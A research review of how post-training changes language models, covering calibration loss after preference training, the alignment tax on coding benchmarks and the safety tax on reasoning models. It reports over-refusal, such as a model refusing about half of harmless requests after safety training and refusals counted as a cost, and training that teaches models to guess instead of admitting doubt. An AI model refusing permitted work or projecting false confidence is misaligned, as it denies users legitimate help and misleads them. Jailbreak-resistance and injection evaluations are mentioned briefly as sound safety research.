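A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Pretraining encourages this because it scores the model on the logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that came next. If an answer is right 70% of the time, the average score for giving it probability $p$ is $0.7\log p+0.3\log(1-p)$, which is highest at $p=0.7$.

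Preference training has no such term. Suppose a base model gives one answer a 60% probability and another 40%, and the first is right 60% of the time. If the reward model scores the first answer 0.2 points higher and $\beta$ is 0.1, the optimal policy gives that answer a 92% probability. The model has learned nothing new about the question, so the first answer is still right only 60% of the time.

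In 2023, OpenAI published the best-known comparison of a model's calibration before and after post-training. It grouped GPT-4's answers to a set of multiple-choice exam questions by confidence, measured the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps, weighting them by group size. This calibration error was 0.7 percentage points for the base model and 7.4 after post-training.

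*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) isolates the preference stage better by comparing three related models: the base model Mistral-7B, a version trained by imitation, and a version that had gone on to DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This result is expected under this mechanism, because imitation uses the same kind of score as pretraining and DPO doesn't.

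The errors can be large. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) found a calibration error of 25.2 points on medical exam questions for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters after imitation and DPO. Using a base model's confidence to correct the trained model's confidence reduced the error to 5.4 points. The same method cut GPT-4o's error from 21.2 to 7.0 points, using a much smaller base model from another company. Developers can therefore repair much of the distortion without retraining.

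Some finished models are better calibrated than their base versions. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025), post-trained Qwen3 models of several sizes had lower calibration errors than their base versions and were better at separating right answers from wrong ones. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), however, argues that reinforcement learning, the last stage of Qwen3's training, had damaged its calibration. After further training by imitation, a 4-billion-parameter version had an average calibration error of only 3.4 points. Both findings can be true, since post-training may improve calibration overall even if its last stage does some harm.

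Reinforcement learning on checkable answers can also distort confidence. In *Know When You're Wrong*, more reinforcement learning reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy, but only because accuracy rose towards confidence that was already too high. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a right-or-wrong score also encourages guessing, because "I don't know" earns the same zero as a wrong answer. A guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 on average, so training on such a score teaches a model to guess rather than admit doubt.

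Some of the overconfidence may come from the chat format. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that earlier studies tested instruction-trained models only as chatbots, so they could not separate the effect of training from that of the format. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* reports that these models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's. An analyst might therefore get a more realistic confidence estimate by pasting the model's bug report into a new conversation as someone else's work.

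How much this matters for sorting bug reports depends on how the analyst uses the confidence figures. Among 100 bugs reported at 90% confidence, about 10 are false alarms if the model is well calibrated and about 31 if it is overconfident by 21 points. An analyst who checks every report can still use the figures to decide which to check first, as long as real bugs tend to get higher confidence than false alarms. An analyst who accepts reports at 90% confidence without checking them would act on about three times as many false alarms as expected.

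Errors on medical exams are a poor predictor of errors on bug reports, where the model has to judge unfamiliar code. The tests of variety in code used short programs, not vulnerabilities. Outsiders also cannot repeat these before-and-after comparisons on the strongest current models, because their developers do not publish the base versions.

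## How preference training can improve technical work

A post-trained model is usually far more useful than its base model, even though post-training can make it lose some abilities and give less varied answers. The main reason is elicitation, or getting a model to use what it already knows. For example, a base model may have learned how to write a sorting function but not that it should write one when asked.

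### Why a capable base model can score badly

A base model given the sentence "Write a function that checks whether a date is valid" may continue with another exercise, because sentences like this often appear online in lists of exercises. If it does write the function, it may write it badly, because it predicts likely code and a lot of public code contains mistakes. Preference training makes both problems rarer, since people prefer answers that do the task properly.

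Training can raise a model's score by getting it to attempt more tasks, even if it gets a smaller share of them right. If a base model attempts half the programming tasks in a test and gets 60% of those right, it scores 30%. If it attempts 98% of them after training and gets 57% of those right, it scores 56%, nearly double, even though it has become slightly worse at programming.

Test scores can also misrepresent a model's technical ability. In *Beyond Functional Correctness*, a master's thesis at York University in Toronto, Sivapiran (2026) tested the base version of CodeLlama-7B, a programming model from Meta. It solved 55.6% of the tasks in MBPP but only 3.0% of those in HumanEval. Both tests consist of short Python tasks, so ignorance of Python probably doesn't explain the low HumanEval score. The instruction-tuned version solved 39.0% of HumanEval and about the same share of MBPP as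 before (54.8%), as one would expect if instruction training mainly taught the model how to respond to HumanEval's prompts.

### Small models lost and large models gained

The best-known evidence that RLHF can raise scores comes from Bai and colleagues, who applied it to models ranging from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They averaged accuracy over seven tests of general knowledge, science questions, common sense and text completion. Without solved examples in the prompt, RLHF lowered the average for small models, in some cases severely, and raised it for the 13-billion and 52-billion-parameter models. With solved examples, the two large models did about as well as their base versions. This pattern would arise if RLHF elicited abilities the base models already had, because solved examples also show a base model what the task is and leave less for training to add.

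The large models improved on every test except TriviaQA, which tests factual knowledge. Bai and colleagues thought that large models did better partly because they are less prone to catastrophic forgetting. They also gave two reasons for caution about the effect of size. Their feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so it may have suited models of that size best. They also listed the possible answers in multiple-choice questions, which helped large models and hurt small ones. The size at which preference training starts to improve results rather than worsen them will have changed since 2022, because newer models of a given size are much more capable.

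### Better code without feedback on code

Bai and colleagues also tested whether ordinary RLHF would damage a specialised skill. They gave the usual training in helpfulness and harmlessness to models that had already received extra training on Python code from GitHub. The feedback contained hardly any code, and the crowdworkers who supplied it probably knew little about programming.

On HumanEval, RLHF again made the small models worse and the large ones better. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the researchers allowed up to 100 attempts per problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt passed. They tried ten settings for how randomly each model chose its words, and used the best one for each number of attempts. The RLHF model did better at every number of attempts tested, from 1 to 100. This suggests that RLHF had not made the model's programs too alike, since that should have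 caused it to fall behind when given many attempts.

The researchers called these improvements modest and found that a prompt helped more. The prompt began with a few sample conversations, including a couple of coding examples, and ended with the assistant claiming to have tested the function and found it correct. With this prompt, the code model without RLHF outscored the RLHF model at many of the attempt counts tested. The prompt changed no weights, so the ability must already have been in the model. Compared with the prompted model, the RLHF model shows a slight alignment tax instead of a bonus.

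RLHF made the models better at identifying code that people value. Given popular and unpopular answers from Stack Overflow, a question site for programmers, the RLHF models favoured the popular ones more strongly than the models they started from did.

When the researchers put buggy code in the prompt, the models usually wrote worse code, and those with RLHF did no better than those without. This is less encouraging for security work, where analysts mostly give a model code that may contain bugs. But analysts want the model to find the bugs, and this experiment only tested whether it could write a correct function after seeing buggy code.

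### GPT-4's exam scores before and after RLHF

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made a similar comparison with a much stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-4, using the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams. The average score was 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after, and the report concluded that post-training had not substantially altered the model's capability.

The prompts included solved questions with explanations, which would have given the base model much of the help that instruction training provides. The comparison therefore tests knowledge more than usefulness. OpenAI did not compare written answers, because its method for collecting them probably favoured a model that could follow instructions.

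GPT-4's scores rose on 13 exams and fell on 15. Chemistry rose from 58.3% to 71.7%, and microeconomics fell from 90.0% to 76.7%. Many of these changes could be due to chance. The microeconomics exam, for example, had only 30 questions, so the drop was just four fewer correct answers. The largest exam, with 1,080 questions that doctors use to test their own knowledge, is more informative. GPT-4's score on it fell from 77.9% to 74.7%, a loss of about 34 questions. But its scores rose by two or three points on three wine exams with about 300 to 400 questions each. The average could stay the same even if the model got slightly worse in particular specialities. None of the 28 exams tested programming or security.

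### Can an alignment tax be negative?

Some alignment researchers argue more broadly from results like these that alignment does not make models less capable. They cite GPT-4, which was both better aligned and far more useful after post-training. They hope to find other techniques that improve both safety and ability, because companies would adopt them out of self-interest.

Critics reply that "useful" and "aligned" overlap in this example. A model that doesn't follow instructions is neither, so teaching it to follow them improves both measures without necessarily making it safer in any other way. On this view, training would cause a real loss of ability if it turned a base model that rarely follows instructions, but sometimes produces brilliant work with the right prompt, into one that is reliably mediocre. Bai and colleagues came close to testing for this. They found no sign of such a loss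 when they gave both models 100 attempts, and a slight sign when they gave the base model a better prompt.

There is also a logical objection. Let $U(\pi)$ be the usefulness of a model $\pi$, and let $S$ be the set of possible models that meet some standard of safety. Then

$$\max_{\pi\in S}U(\pi)\;\le\;\max_{\pi}U(\pi)$$

because every model in $S$ is also one of the possible models. The best safe model can at most equal the best model of any kind, so the lowest possible tax is zero. A negative tax only shows that the comparison model was not as useful as it could have been. Supporters can accept this, since no developer has the best possible model, and a technique that improves the one they do have is worth using.

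A more practical objection is that refusals are a drawback every time someone uses a model, even if RLHF leaves every skill intact. If raters had rewarded only helpfulness, the model would probably have been at least as capable and refused less often. Critics add that alignment can still have an opportunity cost if spending the same money on ordinary training would have improved the model more.

Some critics also worry that a better chatbot is weak evidence about more powerful systems, where a safe version could still be harder to build than a dangerous one. Supporters of the argument concede this.

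### Separating helpfulness from harmlessness

We would need a comparison with a helpful-only model to settle the objection about refusals. Bai and colleagues did measure how strongly helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted in their reward models. When they made harmlessness count ten times as much in training, accuracy at judging helpfulness fell by 7.4% in the smallest model and 1.5% in the largest, so the conflict was much milder in large models but did not disappear.

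Developers make helpful-only versions of their models. While developing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested several snapshots with broad safety training and several with harmlessness training removed, to track how dangerous abilities developed. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported testing whether a helpful-only version could run an online influence campaign, because the finished model refused. Anthropic also ran this kind of test on a helpful-only version of Claude Mythos 5.1. These tests estimate how much harm a model could do without its refusals, but they don't measure how much worse the finished model is at legitimate work.

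OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) comes closer, because it gives scores for "pre-mitigation" and "post-mitigation" versions on several of the same tests.

| Test | Pre-mitigation | Post-mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing real software problems (SWE-bench Verified) | 35% | 38% |
| Multi-step tasks in a Linux terminal | 25% | 40% |
| Multiple-choice questions from OpenAI's job interviews | 80% | 80% |
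| Finding errors in laboratory procedures | 18% | 18% |
| Multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology | 83% | 85% |
| Written questions on making biological weapons (five stages) | 0–59% | 0% |

The post-mitigation model did at least as well as the pre-mitigation model on every test except the last, where it scored zero because it refused. In this case the safeguards reduced the range of tasks the model would perform, but its multiple-choice answers suggest that they left its underlying knowledge of biology intact.

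The mitigations probably did not cause the gains. Learning to refuse is very unlikely to raise a score on terminal tasks from 25% to 40%. OpenAI tested early post-trained versions of GPT-4.5 as well as the launched model, so the pre-mitigation version may also have had less training in general skills. If so, the launched model's extra general training could hide a small loss from safety training. The three-point gain on SWE-bench is about 14 of 477 tasks, which could be due to chance.

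The card also omits the most relevant comparison, because it gives only the post-mitigation model's scores on hacking challenges. With 12 attempts at each challenge, the model completed 53% at high-school level, 16% at college level and 2% at professional level.

Other OpenAI system cards from early 2025 also use the distinction, but to judge risk. The *o3-mini system card* rates the pre-mitigation model's cybersecurity risk as low, and the *deep research system card* compares how often attackers could hijack each version with instructions hidden in web pages or other text.

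A cleaner way to isolate any loss of capability from safety training is to take a finished model, give it safety training alone, and test it again. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) did this with three families of models. Consistency training teaches a model to respond to a manipulative prompt as it would to a plain one. The study used tests of graduate-level science, mathematics and instruction-following to compare supervised versions of this training with a version in which the model learns from its own current answers.

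How much ability the model lost depended heavily on the training method. When the researchers trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to resist jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around refusals), the supervised method cut its accuracy on all three tests to single digits, while the new method preserved much more of its ability. When they trained the same model not to flatter users, supervised training lowered its scores by 15 to 35 points, while the new method kept them within about 7 points of the original scores.

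*Safety Instincts* (2025) included two programming tests in a similar comparison across four models. Supervised safety training made the models less capable, and DPO had mixed effects. A third method, which needs only prompts and no example answers, preserved or improved the models' scores in programming, mathematics and general knowledge. It also blocked more than 98% of jailbreak attempts on average. Safety training can therefore have little effect on standard programming scores, though a poor choice of method can make a model much less capable.

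### Teaching models to prefer better code

The same training methods can teach a model to prefer good code over bad. Sivapiran tried this with five open models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, using both the base and the instruction-tuned version of each. The models wrote several answers to each programming task, and a program ran them to see which passed. Each training pair combined a passing answer, marked as preferred, with a failing one, marked as rejected. Each model first learned to imitate the preferred answers, then went through DPO.

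This differs from RLHF because tests replaced human judgement. *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM* (2026), the conference version of the study, describes preferences in code generation as objective for this reason. The table shows the share of HumanEval problems that each model solved at the first attempt.

| Model | Base | Base after DPO | Instruction-tuned | Instruction-tuned after DPO |
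|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 72.0% | 73.8% | 85.4% | 85.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 37.2% | 53.0% | 61.0% | 56.1% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 3.0% | 1.8% | 39.0% | 37.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 33.5% | 34.1% | 66.5% | 66.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | 46.3% | 43.9% | 72.0% | 73.2% |

The base version of Llama gained 16 points, but all five base models still did worse after DPO than their instruction-tuned versions had done before it. Among the instruction-tuned models, which are what most people use, one improved slightly, two stayed the same and two got worse. Sivapiran also tried BoNBoN, which trains a model to copy the best of several answers and avoid the worst. It improved none of the instruction-tuned models on HumanEval and lowered the scores of four.

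A model could also get worse even if its score on one benchmark stayed the same. Qwen's HumanEval score stayed at 85.4%, but it did worse on EvoEval, which alters familiar problems so that models can't rely on having seen them before. On problems with subtle changes, its score fell from 84% to 78%.

The training rewarded only working code, so these losses did not come from teaching the models to refuse requests or be harmless. Most of Llama's loss came in the imitation stage, before DPO began. A fall in programming scores after preference training is therefore not evidence that safety tuning caused it.

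Sivapiran ran a separate experiment on quality, with preference pairs meant to teach readability, efficiency, style, clear explanation and following instructions. GPT-3.5 then gave the models' answers to 500 problems ratings out of 10. The thesis reports that quality improved more reliably than correctness, with average gains of 10.6% and 4.9% in the instruction-tuned models. However, its overall ratings for those models changed unevenly after DPO. Llama's rose from 5.42 to 6.53 and CodeLlama's fell from 0.60 to 0.44, while the other three barely changed.

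None of the quality ratings measured security. To improve it, Sivapiran used a method that doesn't change the model's weights. When a model failed to write working, secure code, a program rewrote the prompt and increased the model's attention to it. Across eight models and five programming languages, this improved security results by 20–33% when models had ten attempts. Some of the gain may come from the extra attempts, because the system used the new prompts only on tasks that had already failed. But the result resembles what Bai and colleagues found with their coding prompt, and it suggests that the models could already write more secure code than they did in response to ordinary requests.

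## What safety training does to reasoning models

Reasoning models beat ordinary ones on hard problems mainly because they write out many intermediate steps before they answer. Safety training could leave such a model's knowledge intact and still make it much worse at hard problems, by teaching it to write fewer or poorer steps.

### How safety examples can damage a thought

Reasoning models often get their safety training in a separate, later stage, and its simplest form is supervised fine-tuning on example responses. Each example has a request $x$, a thought $t$ and an answer $a$, and training lowers

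$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \pi(t_i,a_i\mid x_i)$$

Training a reasoning model on example refusals makes every word of the examples more probable, including the thoughts that precede each refusal. If those thoughts are always the same short sentence, the model learns to write that sentence and stop reasoning. If the examples contain only harmful requests, they don't teach the model to limit this habit to such requests, so it can spread to mathematics problems.

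The start of a model's reasoning strongly influences the rest. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) made four models continue from the first 200 words of reasoning by a fifth, related model, the least safe of the five. The average share of safe answers fell from about 58% to 37%. Flawed openings also led models to wrong answers in mathematics.

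A slight loss of accuracy at each step can add up over a long chain of reasoning. Suppose a solution takes 300 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that makes a mistake in one step out of 1,000 gets 74% of its solutions right, while a model that makes a mistake in one step out of 200 gets 22%. Real models correct some of their own mistakes, so the effect is usually milder.

A model's safety score can also improve because the model has stopped reasoning. In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested R1-7B, a small model that DeepSeek distilled from its much larger DeepSeek-R1 by training it on the larger model's outputs. Forcing R1-7B to skip its reasoning raised the share of safe responses to a set of harmful requests from 36.4% to 99.7%.

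To measure the damage, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define a model's reasoning performance as its average score on harmless problems:

$$J_r(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_r,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R_r(x,y)\big]$$

Here $D_r$ is the collection of problems, and $R_r$ scores each response, for example 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. If $\theta_0$ stands for the weights before safety training and $\theta$ for the weights after it, the loss of reasoning, or safety tax, is

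$$T_r=\max\big(0,\;J_r(\theta_0)-J_r(\theta)\big)$$

This is an alignment tax measured against the reasoning model before safety training, except that a gain counts as zero. The result depends on which problems are in $D_r$, because a gain in one subject can hide a loss in another.

### The cost of learning 1,000 refusals

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) report the best-known measurement in *Safety Tax*. They started with s1.1-32B, an open 32-billion-parameter reasoning model that other researchers had built from an ordinary Qwen model. They trained all its weights on 1,000 harmful requests paired with safe responses, making five passes through the examples.

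The researchers compared two sets of training examples. In DirectRefusal, which they created, every example contained the same thought, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. In the other set, a sample from SafeChain, each refusal followed long reasoning about the request. They then tested the models on competition mathematics (AIME24), graduate-level science (GPQA) and a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH500). The harmful score is the percentage of 1,000 harmful requests that received an answer a separate model judged harmful.

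| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, before reasoning training | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.7 |
| Reasoning model | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.4 |
| After direct refusals | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.8 |
| After reasoned refusals | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.8 |

Training on direct refusals took ten minutes on eight processors and lowered average accuracy by 31 points, more than the 23 points that reasoning training had added. Training on reasoned refusals lowered accuracy by only 7 points, but it left the model almost twice as likely to give a harmful answer as the ordinary model it came from.

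Huang and colleagues repeated the GPQA test on two other reasoning models built from the same Qwen model. Training on direct refusals lowered each model's score by about 15 points. Training on 1,000 examples of reasoned refusals affected the two models very differently. LIMO's GPQA score fell by 8 points and it became no safer, as its harmful score went from 29.5 to 30.5. The other model, which DeepSeek distilled from DeepSeek-R1, lost only one point on GPQA, falling from 55.56 to 54.55, and its harmful score fell from 50.7 to 42.1.

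### Why SafeChain's developers found almost no loss

Jiang and colleagues, who created the SafeChain data, had reached a more encouraging conclusion. They collected 50,000 requests and had a 70-billion-parameter model from the DeepSeek-R1 family respond to each one five times. They kept a request only if a safety classifier judged all five responses safe, then picked one of the five at random. This left 40,000 examples, 55% of them with harmless requests.

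They trained two small DeepSeek models on these examples. For comparison, they trained each model on the same requests with answers from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model that doesn't write thoughts. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on three programming tests and one mathematics test, and the percentage of safe responses to jailbreak prompts. LiveCodeBench consists of contest problems, which are much harder than the short Python tasks in HumanEval and MBPP.

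| Model and safety data | LiveCodeBench | HumanEval | MBPP | MATH-500 | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B, none | 39.3 | 39.0 | 38.9 | 83.4 | 49.6 |
| R1-7B, answers without thoughts | 14.5 | 62.2 | 48.9 | 79.4 | 96.8 |
| R1-7B, SafeChain | 39.6 | 63.4 | 49.7 | 83.6 | 61.2 |
| R1-8B, none | 40.4 | 45.1 | 28.3 | 86.6 | 48.8 |
| R1-8B, answers without thoughts | 17.4 | 51.2 | 28.6 | 70.0 | 97.2 |
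| R1-8B, SafeChain | 40.5 | 54.9 | 29.9 | 83.2 | 62.8 |

Training on answers without thoughts cut each model's score on the contest problems in LiveCodeBench by more than half. Scores on HumanEval, which tests short programs, rose, so a developer who used only that benchmark would have concluded that the training had helped. Training on SafeChain didn't lower LiveCodeBench scores.

The HumanEval gains probably do not reflect greater programming skill. Sun and colleagues also tested R1-7B before any safety training, and it solved 89.6% of HumanEval, compared with 39.0% in Jiang and colleagues' test. The two teams' LiveCodeBench scores for the model were almost the same. Jiang and colleagues had the models always choose the most probable next word, which can make a reasoning model get stuck repeating itself. Safety training may have stopped this repetition without making the models better programmers.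 The most striking gain in mathematics is also weak evidence of greater skill. R1-8B's AIME24 score rose from 16.7% to 43.3%, but the test has only 30 problems, so the model went from solving 5 to solving 13, and R1-7B solved two fewer after safety training.

Even without these doubtful gains, Jiang and colleagues found little damage, while Huang and colleagues found a clear loss. Jiang's models saw 80,000 examples, counting repeats, and Huang's saw only 5,000, so the amount of training can't explain the difference. But Jiang's team used a learning rate one-fifth as high, so each example changed the weights less. More than half of the requests in Jiang's training data were harmless, whereas Huang's team used only harmful ones. The harmless requests gave Jiang's models practice at thinking a request through and then helping.

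The choice of model probably mattered too. Jiang and colleagues trained models from the DeepSeek-R1 family on thoughts from a larger member of that family. Huang and colleagues suggest that text from the same family does less damage, because the model that lost only one point in their study also belonged to the DeepSeek-R1 family. Results from Peng and colleagues, who tested SafeChain versions of two DeepSeek models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, support this explanation. One model's MATH-500 score fell by 1.6 points and the other's rose by 3.2. Both improved slightly on GSM8K, and neither changed on AIME24. But the safety gains were limited. Safe responses to harmful requests rose from 57.8% to 68.1% in the smaller model and from 68.7% to 69.7% in the larger one.

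### Is reinforcement learning less harmful?

Huang and colleagues used heavy supervised fine-tuning, not RLHF, and they caution that their results may not carry over to reinforcement learning. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning for the safety stage of DeepSeek-R1, and aimed to refine the model's reasoning at the same time.

Sun and colleagues made a more direct comparison by giving DeepSeek models of three sizes several kinds of safety training, then averaging their scores on AIME24, MATH-500, LiveCodeBench, HumanEval and MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The supervised method in the table, STAR-1, uses about 1,000 examples with reasoning based on written safety policies. The two reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, rewarded the model when a judge rated its response as safe.

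| Model size | Before safety training | STAR-1 (supervised) | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.9 | 43.5 | 44.1 | 44.2 |
| 7 billion | 65.5 | 61.5 | 62.1 | 61.8 |
| 14 billion | 73.4 | 68.7 | 72.2 | 72.5 |

Reinforcement learning lowered average scores by 1 to 4 points, slightly less than supervised training did at the two smaller model sizes and much less at the largest. Scores fell further on hard programming problems. PPO lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's LiveCodeBench score from 39.8% to 31.3%, and the 14-billion-parameter model's from 50.0% to 45.2%. This experiment is closer to RLHF than Huang's, but the reward came from a language model's judgement of safety rather than from people's preferences.

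Reinforcement learning can also reduce accuracy without making a model safer. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) trained VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, with GRPO. Its accuracy on 200 mathematics problems fell from 93.0% to 88.0%, while the share of unsafe responses barely changed, from 15.4% to 15.2%.

None of these experiments tested security work. Tracing how an attacker's input could reach a vulnerable line of code also takes many steps, so safety training may make models worse at it, as it did with contest programming. But security analysts usually look for flaws in existing code rather than write new programs, as contests require.

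### Rewriting the safety data in the model's own words

If unfamiliar text causes the damage, developers could have the model rewrite the safety examples before learning from them. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this method, which they call DGR, in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. They asked the model to put each example's reasoning into its own words, then to do the same with the answer. They kept the original passage if the rewrite ran past 5,000 tokens or commented on the rewriting task.

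The mechanism resembles the one that makes models forget less under reinforcement learning than under imitation. When training makes a word more likely, it pushes up the word's score in proportion to 1 minus the probability the model already gives it. The push is therefore about twice as strong for a word with a 1% chance (0.99) as for one with a 50% chance (0.5). Text in a style different from the model's own contains many low-probability words, so the model has to change more to imitate it.

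Xie and colleagues tried three sets of safety data on s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of the main model in Huang's study. Before safety training, it averaged 57.8% on four tests of science, mathematics and general knowledge, and 38.3% of its responses to harmful requests were safe. The table shows the same two averages after training.

| Safety data | Reasoning, original text | Reasoning, rewritten text | Safety, original text | Safety, rewritten text |
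|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |

Rewriting recovered about three-quarters of the loss with DirectRefusal, but the model still scored 9 points lower than it did originally. It recovered only a fifth of the loss with STAR-1. The benefit was largest for DirectRefusal and R1-ACT, whose thoughts follow fixed patterns, and smallest for STAR-1, whose thoughts are more varied. This suggests that rewriting helps partly by breaking up a repeated formula, not only by matching the model's style.

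In another experiment, the researchers kept the number of DirectRefusal examples at 600 and changed only the share that the model had rewritten. As that share rose from none to all, accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%, and the model's responses to mathematics problems became more like those it gave before safety training. This is better evidence than a comparison of different datasets, because the requests stayed the same. But rewriting can change the length of a thought as well as its style, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

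DGR also helped the 32-billion-parameter version of the model. Its average score on a similar set of tests was 68.4% before safety training, 47.0% after ordinary training on DirectRefusal and 60.1% after training on the rewritten version. The safety score was slightly lower with the rewritten data, at 93.9% instead of 97.0%, mostly because the model resisted fewer jailbreaks. None of the tests involved code.

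Some of these scores are lower than the models' real ability. The researchers limited thought and answer together to 5,000 tokens, which may have cut off long solutions. On the general knowledge test, s1.1-7B scored 28.7% before safety training, half the score of an ordinary Qwen model of the same size. If the limit mainly hurt the model that thought longest, the true loss from safety training would be larger than reported.

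A model may need very little safety data. Ten DirectRefusal examples raised s1.1-7B's safety score from 38.3% to 89.3%, and Xie and colleagues conclude that such training mostly activates knowledge the model already has. Since larger amounts of unrewritten data did more damage to reasoning, a developer might avoid much of the loss by stopping early. However, the ten examples, like the full dataset, made the model refuse about half of the harmless requests it was tested on.

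*RealSafe-R1* also uses familiar text, but on a larger scale. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 15,000 safety examples for training models that had already learned from its outputs. The paper reports that after this training the models were safer and kept their reasoning ability.

### Limiting what safety training can change

Another approach is to restrict the changes to the weights. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and trains only a small addition to it:

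$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 1, $B$ is a single column and $A$ a single row, so training adjusts only 8,192 numbers. This is enough for a simple change in behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, but leaves little room to disturb the many separate patterns that reasoning depends on.

*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that LoRA made models about as safe as full training did, while keeping their reasoning close to its original level on four tests covering mathematics, science and code generation. A rank of 1 gave the best balance of safety and reasoning, and changing the middle layers worked better than changing early or late ones.

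LoRA can also preserve reasoning because the model learns nothing from the safety training. When Xie and colleagues used a compressed form of LoRA to train s1.1-7B on the original DirectRefusal data, the model's reasoning average was 58.0%, but its scores on all three safety tests did not change. Using the same method with the rewritten data raised its safety score from 38.3% to 98.7% and almost completely removed the reasoning loss on these tests. The reasoning average went from 57.8% to 59.2%, as two of the four scores rose and the other two fell by about half a point.

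Developers can also freeze only the weights that matter most for reasoning. Xie and colleagues describe a method called RPSA that finds them with a quantity known as Fisher information:

$$F_i=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^{2}\right]$$

The method scores each weight $\theta_i$ by how strongly a small change to it would alter the probabilities of the model's responses to reasoning problems. Safety training then leaves the highest-scoring weights unchanged. This addresses the problem, described earlier, of directions that reduce the model's abilities, but it can only protect skills needed to solve the chosen problems.

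*SAFEPATH* restricts the text the model is trained on rather than the changes to its weights. The model learns to begin its reasoning about harmful requests with a fixed eight-token safety reminder, and the rest of the reasoning is not trained. The model therefore never learns to imitate short reasoning that ends in a refusal.

Latif and colleagues let all the weights change but kept pulling them back towards their starting values. Their method, ESPG, makes 30 slightly altered copies of a model, scores each copy's responses, and moves the weights towards the copies that did best. It lowered VibeThinker-3B's share of unsafe responses from 15.4% to 9.9%, and the model solved one fewer of the 200 mathematics problems. Without the pull towards the starting values, 13.8% of responses were unsafe and the model solved three fewer problems. The researchers ran each version only once, so these small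 differences in mathematics could be due to chance.

### Training for safety and reasoning together

Sun and colleagues tried to prevent the loss during training by including reasoning problems in every update. They first taught the model to assess whether requests were harmful, using just 100 examples. They then trained it with GRPO on a mixture of harmful requests, harmless requests and problems in mathematics, coding and other subjects. For harmful requests, a language model rewarded thoughts that checked for harm, responses free of harmful content, agreement between thought and answer, and useful advice. For coding problems, they ran the program to determine the reward.

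At each step, the algorithm calculates two directions in which to change the weights: $g_s$, which improves safety, and $g_r$, which improves reasoning. If $\eta$ is the size of the step, adding the safety change lowers reasoning performance by approximately

$$-\eta\, g_s\cdot g_r$$

This is a loss only when the dot product $g_s\cdot g_r$ is negative, which means that the two directions partly oppose each other. In that case, the method removes the opposing part of the safety change:

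$$\tilde g_s=g_s-\frac{\min(0,\;g_s\cdot g_r)}{\lVert g_r\rVert^{2}}\,g_r$$

Suppose $g_r=(1,0)$ and $g_s=(-0.6,\,0.8)$. Their dot product is −0.6, so the corrected safety change is $(0,\,0.8)$. It no longer works against reasoning and keeps 80% of its original length.

Sun and colleagues prove that any remaining loss comes only from the curvature of the reasoning score, and that small steps keep this loss small. But the proof covers only the kinds of problem used to calculate $g_r$. The method also favours reasoning problems that conflict least with safety training, so it can remove less of the safety change. That could leave out the skills that most need protection. Finding exploitable flaws may be one of them, because it resembles the harmful requests the model is learning to refuse.

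The table shows results before and after this training. The ability average covers the same five tests as before.

| Model size | Safety average | Ability average | LiveCodeBench | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 31.0 to 82.7 | 45.9 to 47.4 | 13.3 to 13.9 | 65.2 to 72.0 |
| 7 billion | 44.0 to 92.8 | 65.5 to 64.8 | 39.8 to 33.7 | 89.6 to 90.2 |
| 14 billion | 65.8 to 94.3 | 73.4 to 73.8 | 50.0 to 51.2 | 88.4 to 90.2 |

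Sun and colleagues say the method effectively eliminates the safety tax. The averages support this, but the 7-billion-parameter model still lost 6 points on LiveCodeBench, or about ten problems out of 166. A lucky score before training probably doesn't explain the drop, because Jiang and colleagues had measured nearly the same score for that model. The method also lowered the general knowledge score of the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 from 86.6% to 85.3%.

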